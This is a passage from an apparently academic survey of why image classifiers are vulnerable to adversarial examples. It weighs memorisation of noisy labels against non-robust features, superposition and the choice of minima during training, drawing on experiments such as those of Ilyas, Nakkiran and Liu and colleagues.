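A steep slope doesn't always mean high adversarial error either, because the slope may be steep only where no attacker can reach from a natural input. The classifier in the sphere example jumps at every wrong label, so its slope is infinite, but its adversarial error tends to zero. Bubeck and Sellke's law therefore concerns how smoothly a model can fit noise, while vulnerability also depends on where the data lie.

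### How large a network must be to memorise robustly

We can also require a network to give the training label of each example to every input within some radius of it. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how many parameters this takes for ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron outputs zero when its total input is negative.

The radius must be smaller than s, half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. Kim and colleagues define the robustness ratio κ as the radius divided by s, so κ lies between 0 and 1. The nearest-neighbour rule achieves every ratio below 1, but it stores all d coordinates of all n examples, or nd numbers.

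Ordinary memorisation is much cheaper. A ReLU network can fit any n distinct examples with about √n parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues show that robustness costs nothing extra at this scale if the ratio is small enough:

| Robustness ratio κ | Parameters that suffice, up to constants and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5n√d) | √n |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) κ^(1/2) |
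| From there to 1 | n d² κ⁴ |

In the middle range, the construction allows an arbitrarily small error. All these figures are for n large compared with the dimension, since the network needs at least one weight for each input.

With the dimensions of CIFAR-10, a network can memorise robustly without extra parameters only up to a ratio of about 7 × 10^(−8), which is too small to be useful. Kim and colleagues also prove that for any n and d, some dataset requires at least κ² min(n − 1, d) neurons in the first hidden layer. At a ratio of 0.5 and the size of CIFAR-10, this is 768 neurons, and therefore at least 2.4 million weights. Their construction guarantees that about 30 billion are enough, ignoring constant factors. The true requirement for the hardest dataset could be anywhere in between.

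If the attacker can change every pixel by a fixed amount, the requirement is stricter. For any ratio above 0.5, the hardest dataset needs a first layer with at least min(n − 1, d) neurons, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Real photographs may be much easier to memorise than the hardest dataset, so these bounds do not show that common networks are too small.

The bounds apply only to the neighbourhoods of training examples. A network could memorise its whole training set robustly and still fail on new inputs, which usually lie outside those neighbourhoods.

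Robust memorisation can do harm when a label is wrong. The network has to give the wrong answer throughout a ball around the mislabelled example, so an attacker only needs to move an input to the edge of that ball to cause an error. A wrong label can also make the task harder elsewhere. If a mislabelled picture lies 0.2 away from a correctly labelled picture of the same true class, s is at most 0.1 for the entire dataset.

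### What decides the outcome

A model can memorise correct labels without becoming vulnerable, and the nearest-neighbour rule shows that it can even do so with a large margin. In these models, the vulnerability comes from fitting noise. The harm depends on whether an attacker can exploit the memorised errors, either by moving an input close to them, as in the clusters, or by moving it along a direction that combines many of them, as in linear regression.

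A model with spare capacity can fit noise smoothly or keep the errors local, but training doesn't necessarily find such a solution. The linear model with 10 million weights could have left most of the noise unfitted, which would have made it more accurate and more robust. It was fragile because exact fitting meant fitting all the noise, and even the shortest weight vector that did so was ten times as long as the true one. For deep networks, we don't know how much of the fragility after fitting wrong labels is unavoidable at their size and how much comes from the solution that training finds.

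## Features that generalise to the test set and still break

Fitting noise can make a model fragile, but so can learning a real pattern that holds on new images. Suppose images of one class are very slightly brighter than images of another. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image averages 0.01 above the midpoint in the bright class and 0.01 below it in the dark class, while independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 hides the difference in any single value. A classifier that averages all the values reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.2/√3072, or about 0.0036, and gets 99.7% of new images right. An attacker can reverse the pattern by moving every value 0.02 towards the other class, and the classifier then gets 99.7% of the images wrong.

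That classifier hasn't memorised anything. Leaving out any one training image hardly changes its answers, and the pattern it relies on would be just as fragile if learned from unlimited data with perfect labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues present the main rival to the memorising explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that real image classifiers are fragile for a similar reason: standard image collections contain many patterns that predict the label well but that people do not notice.

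### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho\qquad\text{for some }\rho>0$$

It is a robust feature if it stays correlated with the label when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

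$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma\qquad\text{for some }\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition even for γ = 0. In the brightness example, the correlation falls from about 0.94 on ordinary images to about −0.94 under an attack of 0.02 per value. With a perturbation budget of 0.005, it would still be 0.47, so the feature would count as robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation budget as well as the data.

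Ordinary training selects features only by how well they predict the label, so it does not favour ears and tails over an equally predictive faint pattern in the pixels. Adversarial training does, because relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss.

The definition is very broad, and Nakkiran (2019) calls it vacuous in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. We can make this counterpart by changing the robust feature's value only at points that natural images never occupy. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition doesn't quite match the intuitive idea, and they base their argument on two experiments.

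### Training on images rebuilt from robust features

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, then trained a network on the result in the ordinary way. They began with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image, they took a different image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. They gave the rebuilt image the original's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, whatever remained of it could not help predict that label.

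As a control, they rebuilt the images in the same way from an ordinary network's features. They tested all the networks on the original test images and capped the straight-line distance between each altered image and its original. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly across an image's 3,072 values, moves each value by about 0.009.

| Training images | Training method | Test accuracy | Adversarial error, budget 0.25 | Adversarial error, budget 0.5 |
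|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 17.5% | 29.1% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 51.8% | 78.2% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 99.2% | 100% |

The networks trained on rebuilt images had as many examples as those trained on the originals and could have memorised them just as easily. Changing only the images still cut adversarial error at the smaller perturbation budget roughly in half, so adversarial vulnerability depends partly on what the training images contain.

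At an attack budget of 0.25, a network trained on images rebuilt from the robust network had an adversarial error of about 23% on its own training images, 38% on test images rebuilt the same way, and 52% on ordinary test images. The rise from 23% to 38% is an ordinary generalisation gap, measured under attack, and memorising could still contribute to it. The rise from 38% to 52% comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images.

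Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. They concluded that networks trained on the rebuilt images are not really robust. Much of the disagreement is about how much the attacker may change an image. With changes limited to a straight-line distance of 0.5, they measured an adversarial error of 81%, close to the earlier 78%. The error was about 88% when the attacker could move every value by up to 4/255, which permits a straight-line distance of up to 0.87. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images does produce more robust networks, but only against small changes.

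### Training on relabelled adversarial images

The second experiment bears more directly on memorising. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a wrong target class for each training image. They used a PGD attack to perturb each image, by a length of at most 0.5, until the network assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it as that class. A person would see nearly unchanged pictures with the wrong labels in the resulting training set.

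They trained a network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on clean, correctly labelled test images. In one version, they picked each target class at random, which occasionally gave an image its true class. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so birds were labelled "cat" and cats "deer". They did the same with nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 3.

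| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet animal groups test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the labels had just as little to do with what a person could see in the images, and the network did no better than guessing on the test images. Here the training images also contained small perturbations, and the new network scored 63.3% on the test images.

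The new network's success on clean images means that the perturbations contained patterns that really do correlate with the target class. If the attacks had only found holes that memorised examples had left in the first network's decision boundary, those holes would have been irrelevant to a new network with different starting weights. The new network could then have fitted the relabelled images only by memorising them, and it would have learned nothing about clean images.

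The version with the next class is even stronger evidence against the memorising explanation, because the visible content of its training images supports a consistent rule in which every bird is labelled a cat and every cat a deer. A network that learned only this rule would get every clean test image wrong. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for 16.2%, so the faint patterns influenced it more than the birds and cats themselves. When they used an adversarially trained network to create the perturbations, the result reversed, and the network trained on those images gave the true class for 5.8% and the next class for 65.5%.

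The first network had learned from correct labels, and the attack passed on some of what it had learned to the second. That doesn't undermine the result, since only knowledge that generalises could have helped on the test set. But some of that knowledge may have been about robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy when the target classes were random. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the version that used the next class as the target, because there the original picture's robust features point to the wrong answer.

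### Attacks that contain no useful pattern

The relabelling experiment shows that PGD attacks exploit useful features, but not that every attack has to. Nakkiran looked for attacks that don't. He suspected that PGD incidentally adds features of the target class, such as some blue that makes a dog look slightly more like an aeroplane.

To avoid this, he trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. His attack lowers the sum

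$$L(f,x',t)\;+\;\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the other ten, x′ is the perturbed image, t is the target class and y is the true class. The attack therefore has to make f give the wrong answer while the other ten still give the right one. Nakkiran then tested whether the attack fooled a freshly trained network that had played no part in creating it. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with the next class in the list as the target.

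| Attack | Fools the network it was made for | Fools a new network | Relabelling: true class on clean test images | Relabelling: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, up to 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, length up to 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length up to 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

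His attacks succeed almost every time against one network but hardly ever against another, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the true classes. He calls such adversarial examples bugs, meaning faults in one classifier rather than patterns in the data. His perturbation budget of 2.5 is five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used, so the table does not show that bugs are as common within smaller budgets.

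These attacks are weak evidence for memorising at best. Nakkiran's networks all trained on CIFAR-10 but had different random starting weights. If their weaknesses came from mislabelled or unusual pictures in CIFAR-10, we would expect other networks that had fitted the same pictures to share many of them. An attack that fools only one network seems to depend on how that network's training run went. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and similarly attributes them to blind spots of one particular set of weights.

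Nakkiran's other example does support the memorising explanation. He generated CIFAR-sized images that were either all black (−1) or all white (1), added random noise of up to 0.1 to each value, and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell black from white under any perturbation of up to 0.9 per value, so a robust solution exists. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per value was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image.

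After one pass over the data, the network was still robust. It became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels, which agrees with the theorems on label noise. Nakkiran reports that the example works only if the pixels are noisy too, presumably because the network could not otherwise tell mislabelled images from the rest. Memorising can therefore cause severe fragility even when the data contain no fragile pattern that helps classification.

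Ilyas and colleagues reply that they claimed only that non-robust features exist and that fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable, not that these features were the only cause. They add that the attacks that don't transfer are exactly the ones from which a new network learns nothing, as their account predicts. This defence works, but it leaves their position compatible with memorising playing a large role in some networks.

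### Features that other kinds of training cannot use

Li and colleagues dispute whether non-robust features should count as features. If every training picture of a cat is stamped with a small meaningless mark, a classifier can learn to use the mark to predict the label, even though the mark contains no information about cats. They suggest that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training, and they tested three that do not use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to respond the same way to altered copies of an image. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

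They trained networks in each of these ways on images rebuilt to contain either robust or non-robust features. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal responses. To compare methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, they found:

| Kind of training | Robust features | Non-robust features |
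|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

The non-robust features kept almost two thirds of their usefulness with supervised training but less than a tenth with contrastive learning. On CIFAR-10, their usefulness fell less, to 0.433 with contrastive learning and 0.307 in the worst case. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that work only for a particular kind of training.

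The result shows that such features are narrow, not that networks memorised them. A supervised network that learns from them still classifies new images correctly, which memorising the training set could not explain. The test also favours large, visible patterns. A network trained without labels to fill in missing patches gains little from a faint pattern, even one that reliably indicates a cat. Li and colleagues have shown that features can be useful for supervised classification without being useful in general, and the rival explanation requires only the former.

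### Why attacks transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues reported that many adversarial examples also fool networks trained from scratch on a disjoint set of images. This is hard to attribute to accidents of one training set. Non-robust features explain it easily, since both sets contain the same patterns and both networks learn them.

If attacks transfer because networks share features, architectures that learn more from one network's adversarial examples should also be easier to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on adversarial images made with a ResNet-50, each relabelled as the next class. Some architectures scored higher than others on clean test images, and after normal training, those same architectures were fooled more often by the ResNet-50's attacks. Five architectures is a small sample, but the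 accidental-holes explanation gives no reason to expect this relation.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa reply that overfitting need not be random. Training on disjoint halves can't rule this out, because a random split gives both halves whatever gaps and biases the collection has. Li and colleagues' results make the reply less convincing, though. They found that attacks transferred well between supervised networks with three different architectures, but poorly between supervised and contrastive networks that both used the ResNet-50 architecture. If gaps in the collection were enough to produce shared weak points, the contrastive networks should have them too. The labels, or the way training uses them, seem to matter more than the pictures alone.

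### Regularities that the training and test sets share

A view between these two is that networks learn regularities of the dataset that happen to hold in its test split but have little to do with the objects. Jo and Bengio (2017) looked for such regularities in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. An image can be written as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies for fine detail. Fourier filtering removes some of these waves. They made two filtered versions each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One version kept only the low frequencies, and the other removed frequencies at random. They chose the filters so that people could still recognise the objects.

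Jo and Bengio used filters to make different versions of an image dataset, then trained networks on one version and tested them on the others. A network that had learned the shapes of horses and ships should have done about equally well on all of them, but accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between test sets. Using much deeper networks reduced the gap only slightly. The networks had evidently learned to depend on details that filtering changed. The filters alter images far more than an adversarial perturbation does, so the experiment shows that the networks failed to generalise to another distribution, but it supports the account of adversarial error only indirectly.

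Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test set but fails when conditions change, like the earlier rule that blue water means a boat. Learning one counts as memorising only in the loosest of the senses given at the start, since it raises neither the memorisation score nor natural error. It is clearer to say that the network generalises only within the distribution it was trained on. If we called this memorising, any pattern shared by the training and test images would count as memorised.

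Non-robust features also differ from shortcuts. Blue water is a shortcut, but an attacker would have to repaint much of the picture to remove it. A faint fur texture might help to identify cats in every photograph and still be easy to reverse. Testing whether non-robust features are quirks of one collection requires images from outside it. Ilyas and colleagues partly did this by testing their relabelled networks on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set with the same ten classes. The network trained with random target classes scored 55%, compared with 63.3% on the original test set, and the one trained with the next class as its target scored 44% on both. So the features are not peculiar to the original test split. However, CIFAR-10.1 comes from the same large pool of small web images, so this test can't rule out that the features are quirks of that pool.

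### Hidden units that mix many features

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) attribute adversarial vulnerability to "dense mixtures" that build up in a network's hidden weights during ordinary training. A hidden unit in such a network responds mainly to one pattern but also very weakly to many others.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 on each of 10,000 others, where all the patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. A natural image might contain ten of the other patterns at full strength, and their effects would partly cancel, leaving about 0.16. An attacker can add 0.002 of each of the 10,000 patterns, choosing the signs so that no effects cancel. The total effect is then 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 1, as much as the unit's own pattern would produce at full strength, although the whole change has a length of only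 0.2.

The same arithmetic made noisy linear regression fragile, where the attacker also changed the input along thousands of directions at once. The weights here mix patterns that many images share, rather than storing the noise in individual training examples as the regression weights did, so the model can be vulnerable without having memorised any image.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove, for a simplified model of data and networks, that adversarial training removes these mixtures through small local changes to the weights. The proof holds for any attack algorithm used to generate the training perturbations. It also predicts that perturbations against an ordinary network should combine many patterns, while those against an adversarially trained network should combine few and look more like parts of real images. Their pictures of perturbations for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 show this change, but we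 cannot tell from them how much of the network's adversarial error came from the mixtures.

Work on superposition offers one explanation for why features mix. A network is in superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all be perpendicular, so increasing one also changes others slightly. This interference does little harm as long as natural inputs contain few features at a time.

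The smallest useful case has four classes in two dimensions, with A pointing east, B north, C west and D south. The true class is whichever has the most evidence in the input. Because A and C point in opposite directions, as do B and D, the network's score for A is the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. Take an input with evidence of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and none for C or D. The network correctly answers A. If an attacker adds 0.2 of evidence for C, the score for A falls to 0.8 and the network answers B, although A still has the most evidence.

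Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how far superposition explained adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks used more superposition and became more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a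 robust one.

Nobody can yet count the true features in a large network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. These auxiliary networks are trained to describe a layer's activity using a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A PGD attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351 in the last stage, but only from 36 to 40 in the first layer.

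Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in the ResNet18, and they know of no other explanation for the better reconstructions. The account of Ilyas and colleagues supplies one. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to represent, and superposition should fall as a side effect. The correlation would then be weak evidence about whether superposition or non-robust features made the original network fragile.

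*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) controlled superposition more tightly. In its synthetic task, which resembles the example with four classes, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the true class is the one with the most. The researchers could therefore recalculate the true class after every attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size they tried. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD found nearly the same perturbations that the geometry predicts (similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction).

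They also used the task to study transfer. They trained networks from different random starts and varied how strongly the inputs for different classes were correlated. Stronger correlations forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way:

| Correlation between classes | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | 33% |
| All classes linked in a ring | 98% |

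So different networks can share weak points without sharing training examples, and without any fragile pattern in the data, if the data lead them to the same arrangement. This makes the transfer of adversarial examples between networks weaker evidence for non-robust features, but it doesn't support the memorising explanation.

These networks are fragile because they have too little capacity, whereas the memorising explanation attributes fragility to too much. Superposition fits better with the finding by Mądry and colleagues that networks need extra capacity to withstand strong attacks.

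For real images, the evidence is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) on CIFAR-10 and restricted the last layer's input to a small number of dimensions. They checked whether interference between the classes predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, so interference between class directions explains the attacks much better in the network with fewer dimensions. Interference could still occur in earlier layers, where the features are harder to identify. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

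They also trained transformers without a forced bottleneck and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Melamed and colleagues proved that a similar penalty makes networks more robust when the data lie on a flat subspace, so weight decay may reduce one source of vulnerability while adding to another. The correlation describes the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed, so it doesn't show whether weight decay, a standard remedy for memorising, makes these networks easier to fool.

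## Non-convex training and the choice among minima

Weight decay, the starting weights, the step size and the order of the training images all affect which of many possible networks training arrives at. The last premise of the memorising argument builds on this by claiming that training, because it is a non-convex problem, may end at a solution that fits the training set but is needlessly fragile elsewhere.

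### Getting stuck

A network with one hidden neuron and one training example is enough to show what non-convexity involves. Suppose the network computes N(x) = v · max(wx, 0), where w and v are its weights, and the example has input 1 and target 1. The loss is

$$L(w,v)=\big(v\max(w,0)-1\big)^2$$

A global minimum is a choice of weights with the lowest possible loss. Here that loss is zero, and any positive w with v = 1/w reaches it, such as (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). The loss is not convex, because a convex loss would stay at zero along the straight line between those two points. Halfway along, w is 5.5 and v is 0.55, so the network outputs about 3 instead of 1 and the loss is about 4.1.

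At a saddle point, the loss has zero slope but falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, the loss at w = v = 0 is 1, and it falls if both weights increase but rises if w increases while v decreases.

A local minimum has no lower loss nearby, but there may be lower loss further away. At w = −1 and v = 1, the neuron outputs zero and the loss is 1. Small changes to either weight leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent stays there.

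A network that has memorised its whole training set has almost no training loss, so it is close to a global minimum. This counts against the simplest form of the claim about non-convexity, which is that training gets stuck in a local minimum where the network has memorised its data. A network stuck at a high loss has underfit its data. The stuck network described here gives the wrong output for its only training example, so it hasn't memorised anything.

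In *Local minima in training of neural networks*, Swirszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) constructed datasets and starting weights for which gradient training gets stuck in a bad local minimum. Large image classifiers rarely have this problem. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained four common architectures on four image datasets, and nearly all of the networks reached 100% training accuracy, even from deliberately bad starting weights. So the version of the claim worth testing is that training finds a poor solution among the many that fit the data.

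### Bad solutions that fit every label

Liu and colleagues created a bad starting point for training without using the true labels. They copied each training image several times, blanked out random pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it fitted these labels, then continued training it on the original images with the true labels.

The experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of training images. Some runs added data augmentation (random crops and flips), an L2 penalty on large weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The table gives test accuracies for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Every version fitted at least 99.99% of the training labels.

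| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With an L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and an L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, the bad start lowered accuracy by almost 29 percentage points, and by as much as 40 on CIFAR-100. Each addition alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, and all three together removed the difference.

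Plain SGD seems to have changed the bad network only as much as necessary. From the bad start, the weights moved by about 21% of their final length, compared with 95% from a random start. With all three additions, they moved by more than twelve times their final length, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the network escaped the region around the bad start. The L2 penalty may have inflated that figure by shrinking the final weights, against which the distance is measured.

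The bad network also memorised more. Its average memorisation score, estimated from the generalisation gap, was about 0.44, compared with 0.15 for the network trained from a random start. Both networks had fitted the same correct labels, so the amount of memorisation depends on how training proceeds as well as on the data.

Liu and colleagues measured robustness using the fast gradient sign method on ResNet50 networks. Small perturbations fooled networks trained with plain SGD from the bad start more easily than networks trained with all three additions. This supports the claim that the choice of minimum contributes to adversarial vulnerability. However, the attack takes only one step, and the networks from the bad start were already much less accurate on clean images, so the comparison doesn't show whether they were especially sensitive to perturbations or just less accurate in general.

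Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced bad minima more directly. They added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a second set of images from the same distribution. On the SVHN house numbers, a ResNet-18 trained this way still classified every training image correctly but got only 28.2% of test images right. A normally trained network with the same starting weights and settings got 97.1% right.

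They also searched for bad minima near the path that ordinary training took on a simple two-dimensional dataset, and found one close to every point they tried. Plots of one of these minima show many training points on small islands of the correct class, surrounded by the other class. An attacker could change the model's answer for those points by moving them only slightly.

Neither experiment shows that ordinary training ends at such a solution. Liu and colleagues had to fit random labels first, and the other experiment rewarded wrong answers on extra images, which amounts to fitting wrong labels. These minima may therefore be fragile because of the wrong labels, and non-convexity may matter mainly because it lets the effects of wrong labels persist after the labels are corrected.

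Avoiding the bad minima restores test accuracy but doesn't make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was as accurate as the best networks in the table, yet small perturbations fooled it on nearly every test image. Theorists have also proved that training leads some two-layer ReLU networks to vulnerable solutions even when robust ones exist.

A model can also memorise its training data and generalise badly when training is convex. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, using pixel values and products of pairs of pixels as its inputs. Training this classifier is a convex problem, so there are no bad local minima. It fitted every training label but reached only 49% test accuracy, compared with 92% for a ResNet with a similar number of weights. They also trained another network with 13 different optimisation methods, and every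 version generalised far better than the linear classifier, so the kind of model made more difference than the training method.

### Learning rate and batch size

SGD estimates the gradient from a batch of S images, so each step includes some random error. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, write a step with learning rate η as

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,g(\theta_k)+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt S}\,\epsilon_k$$

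where g is the gradient over the whole training set and ε is random noise whose size doesn't depend on η or S. After k steps, the gradient terms have moved the weights in proportion to kη, and the variance of the accumulated noise is proportional to kη²/S. The noise per unit of progress therefore depends only on η/S. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should change little, and in their experiments the training curves did match until the values became too large.

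They then trained networks on MNIST with 25% or 50% of the labels replaced at random, varying η/S by a factor of up to 800. Among networks that had fitted at least 99.9% of the random labels, those trained with a higher ratio were more accurate on held-out images. Noisier training had therefore limited the damage from memorising wrong labels. This agrees with Paleka and Sanyal's suggestion that the harm from a wrong label depends on how far the network spreads the error, although Jastrzębski and colleagues measured test accuracy, not adversarial error.

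Their explanation is that noise steers training towards wide minima, where the loss curves gently. In a simplified model where the noise is equally strong in every direction and training runs for an extremely long time, the odds of ending in minimum A instead of minimum B are

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\sqrt{\frac{\det H_B}{\det H_A}}\;\exp\!\Big(c\,\frac{L_B-L_A}{\eta/S}\Big)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, L is the loss at the minimum, and c is a positive constant. The square root favours the wider minimum, and the exponential favours the one with the lower loss. More noise weakens the second effect.

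But if both networks fit the training set perfectly, L is the same for both and the exponential equals 1. The odds then favour the wider minimum by the same factor at any noise level. So this calculation doesn't explain why more noise helped the networks that had all memorised MNIST. The explanation must lie in how training reaches a solution, but the formula only describes where training eventually settles.

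Huang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that training finds wide minima because they take up more space. On SVHN, they estimated that the low-loss region around a good minimum has at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the region around a bad one. A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of their CIFAR-10 model, a region only 9% wider in every direction has about 10^10,000 times the volume.

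### What a network learns first

Networks learn shared patterns before they fit random labels, so a network tends to contain less memorised noise early in training. Arpit and colleagues, who found this order, also measured how much individual examples affected the loss later in training. Only some examples had a large effect when the data were real, but nearly all did when the data were random. We would expect this if a network can learn most real images from a common rule but has to store random ones separately.

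Their critical sample ratio, the share of held-out images with a nearby point that the network classifies differently, tracks how the decision boundary changes during training. They searched for such points with repeated gradient-sign steps, adding random noise to each step so that the search wouldn't stop where the gradient was zero. The search could change each pixel value by at most about 1/27 of the 8/255 that Nakkiran allowed.

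On CIFAR-10, the ratio for held-out images rose gradually during training and then levelled off. It did so with real data, with random labels, and with noise in place of the images, but it ended much higher in the two random cases.

The ratio rises sharply when a network starts to fit noise, which is a reason to stop training early. If some labels are wrong, a network stopped when its accuracy on held-out images peaks has learned most of the common patterns but fitted few of the wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues found that far fewer attacks succeeded at that stage, and Nakkiran's network for black and white images was robust after a single pass over the data.

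Early stopping helps less when the labels are correct. The ratio rises with real data too, so a network's boundary moves closer to ordinary images even when there are few wrong labels to memorise. Test accuracy may also keep improving, in which case it gives no signal to stop. Stopping anyway could prevent the network from learning rare but correctly labelled examples, which Feldman argues an accurate model has to memorise.

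A low ratio early in training doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the ratio is calculated without the true label. A CIFAR-10 network that classified every image as a frog would have a ratio of zero and an adversarial error of 90%.

Zhang and colleagues found that regularisers mostly fail to prevent memorising, but a well-chosen setting can make it much slower without ending training early. Arpit and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 and on a copy with random labels. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, was best at hindering the network from fitting random labels without reducing its accuracy on real ones, especially when combined with adversarial training.

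### Why a flat minimum might be robust

At a flat minimum, the training loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Many researchers associate flatness with better generalisation, and a simple calculation suggests that it could also protect against adversarial attacks.

Suppose the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the layer computes W(x + δ). We can get exactly the same result by leaving the input alone and changing the weights:

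$$\Delta=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},\qquad (W+\Delta)x=Wx+W\delta=W(x+\delta)$$

The later layers receive the same numbers in both cases, so the loss is the same. The size of the weight change satisfies

$$\frac{\|\Delta\|}{\|W\|}\;\le\;\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}$$

The weights never have to change by a larger percentage than the input did. A uniformly grey CIFAR-sized image at half brightness has a length of about 27.7, and changing each of its values by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, or 6.3%. If the loss on that image stays low whenever the first layer's weights change by up to 6.3%, no attack that changes each value by at most 8/255 can raise the loss much.

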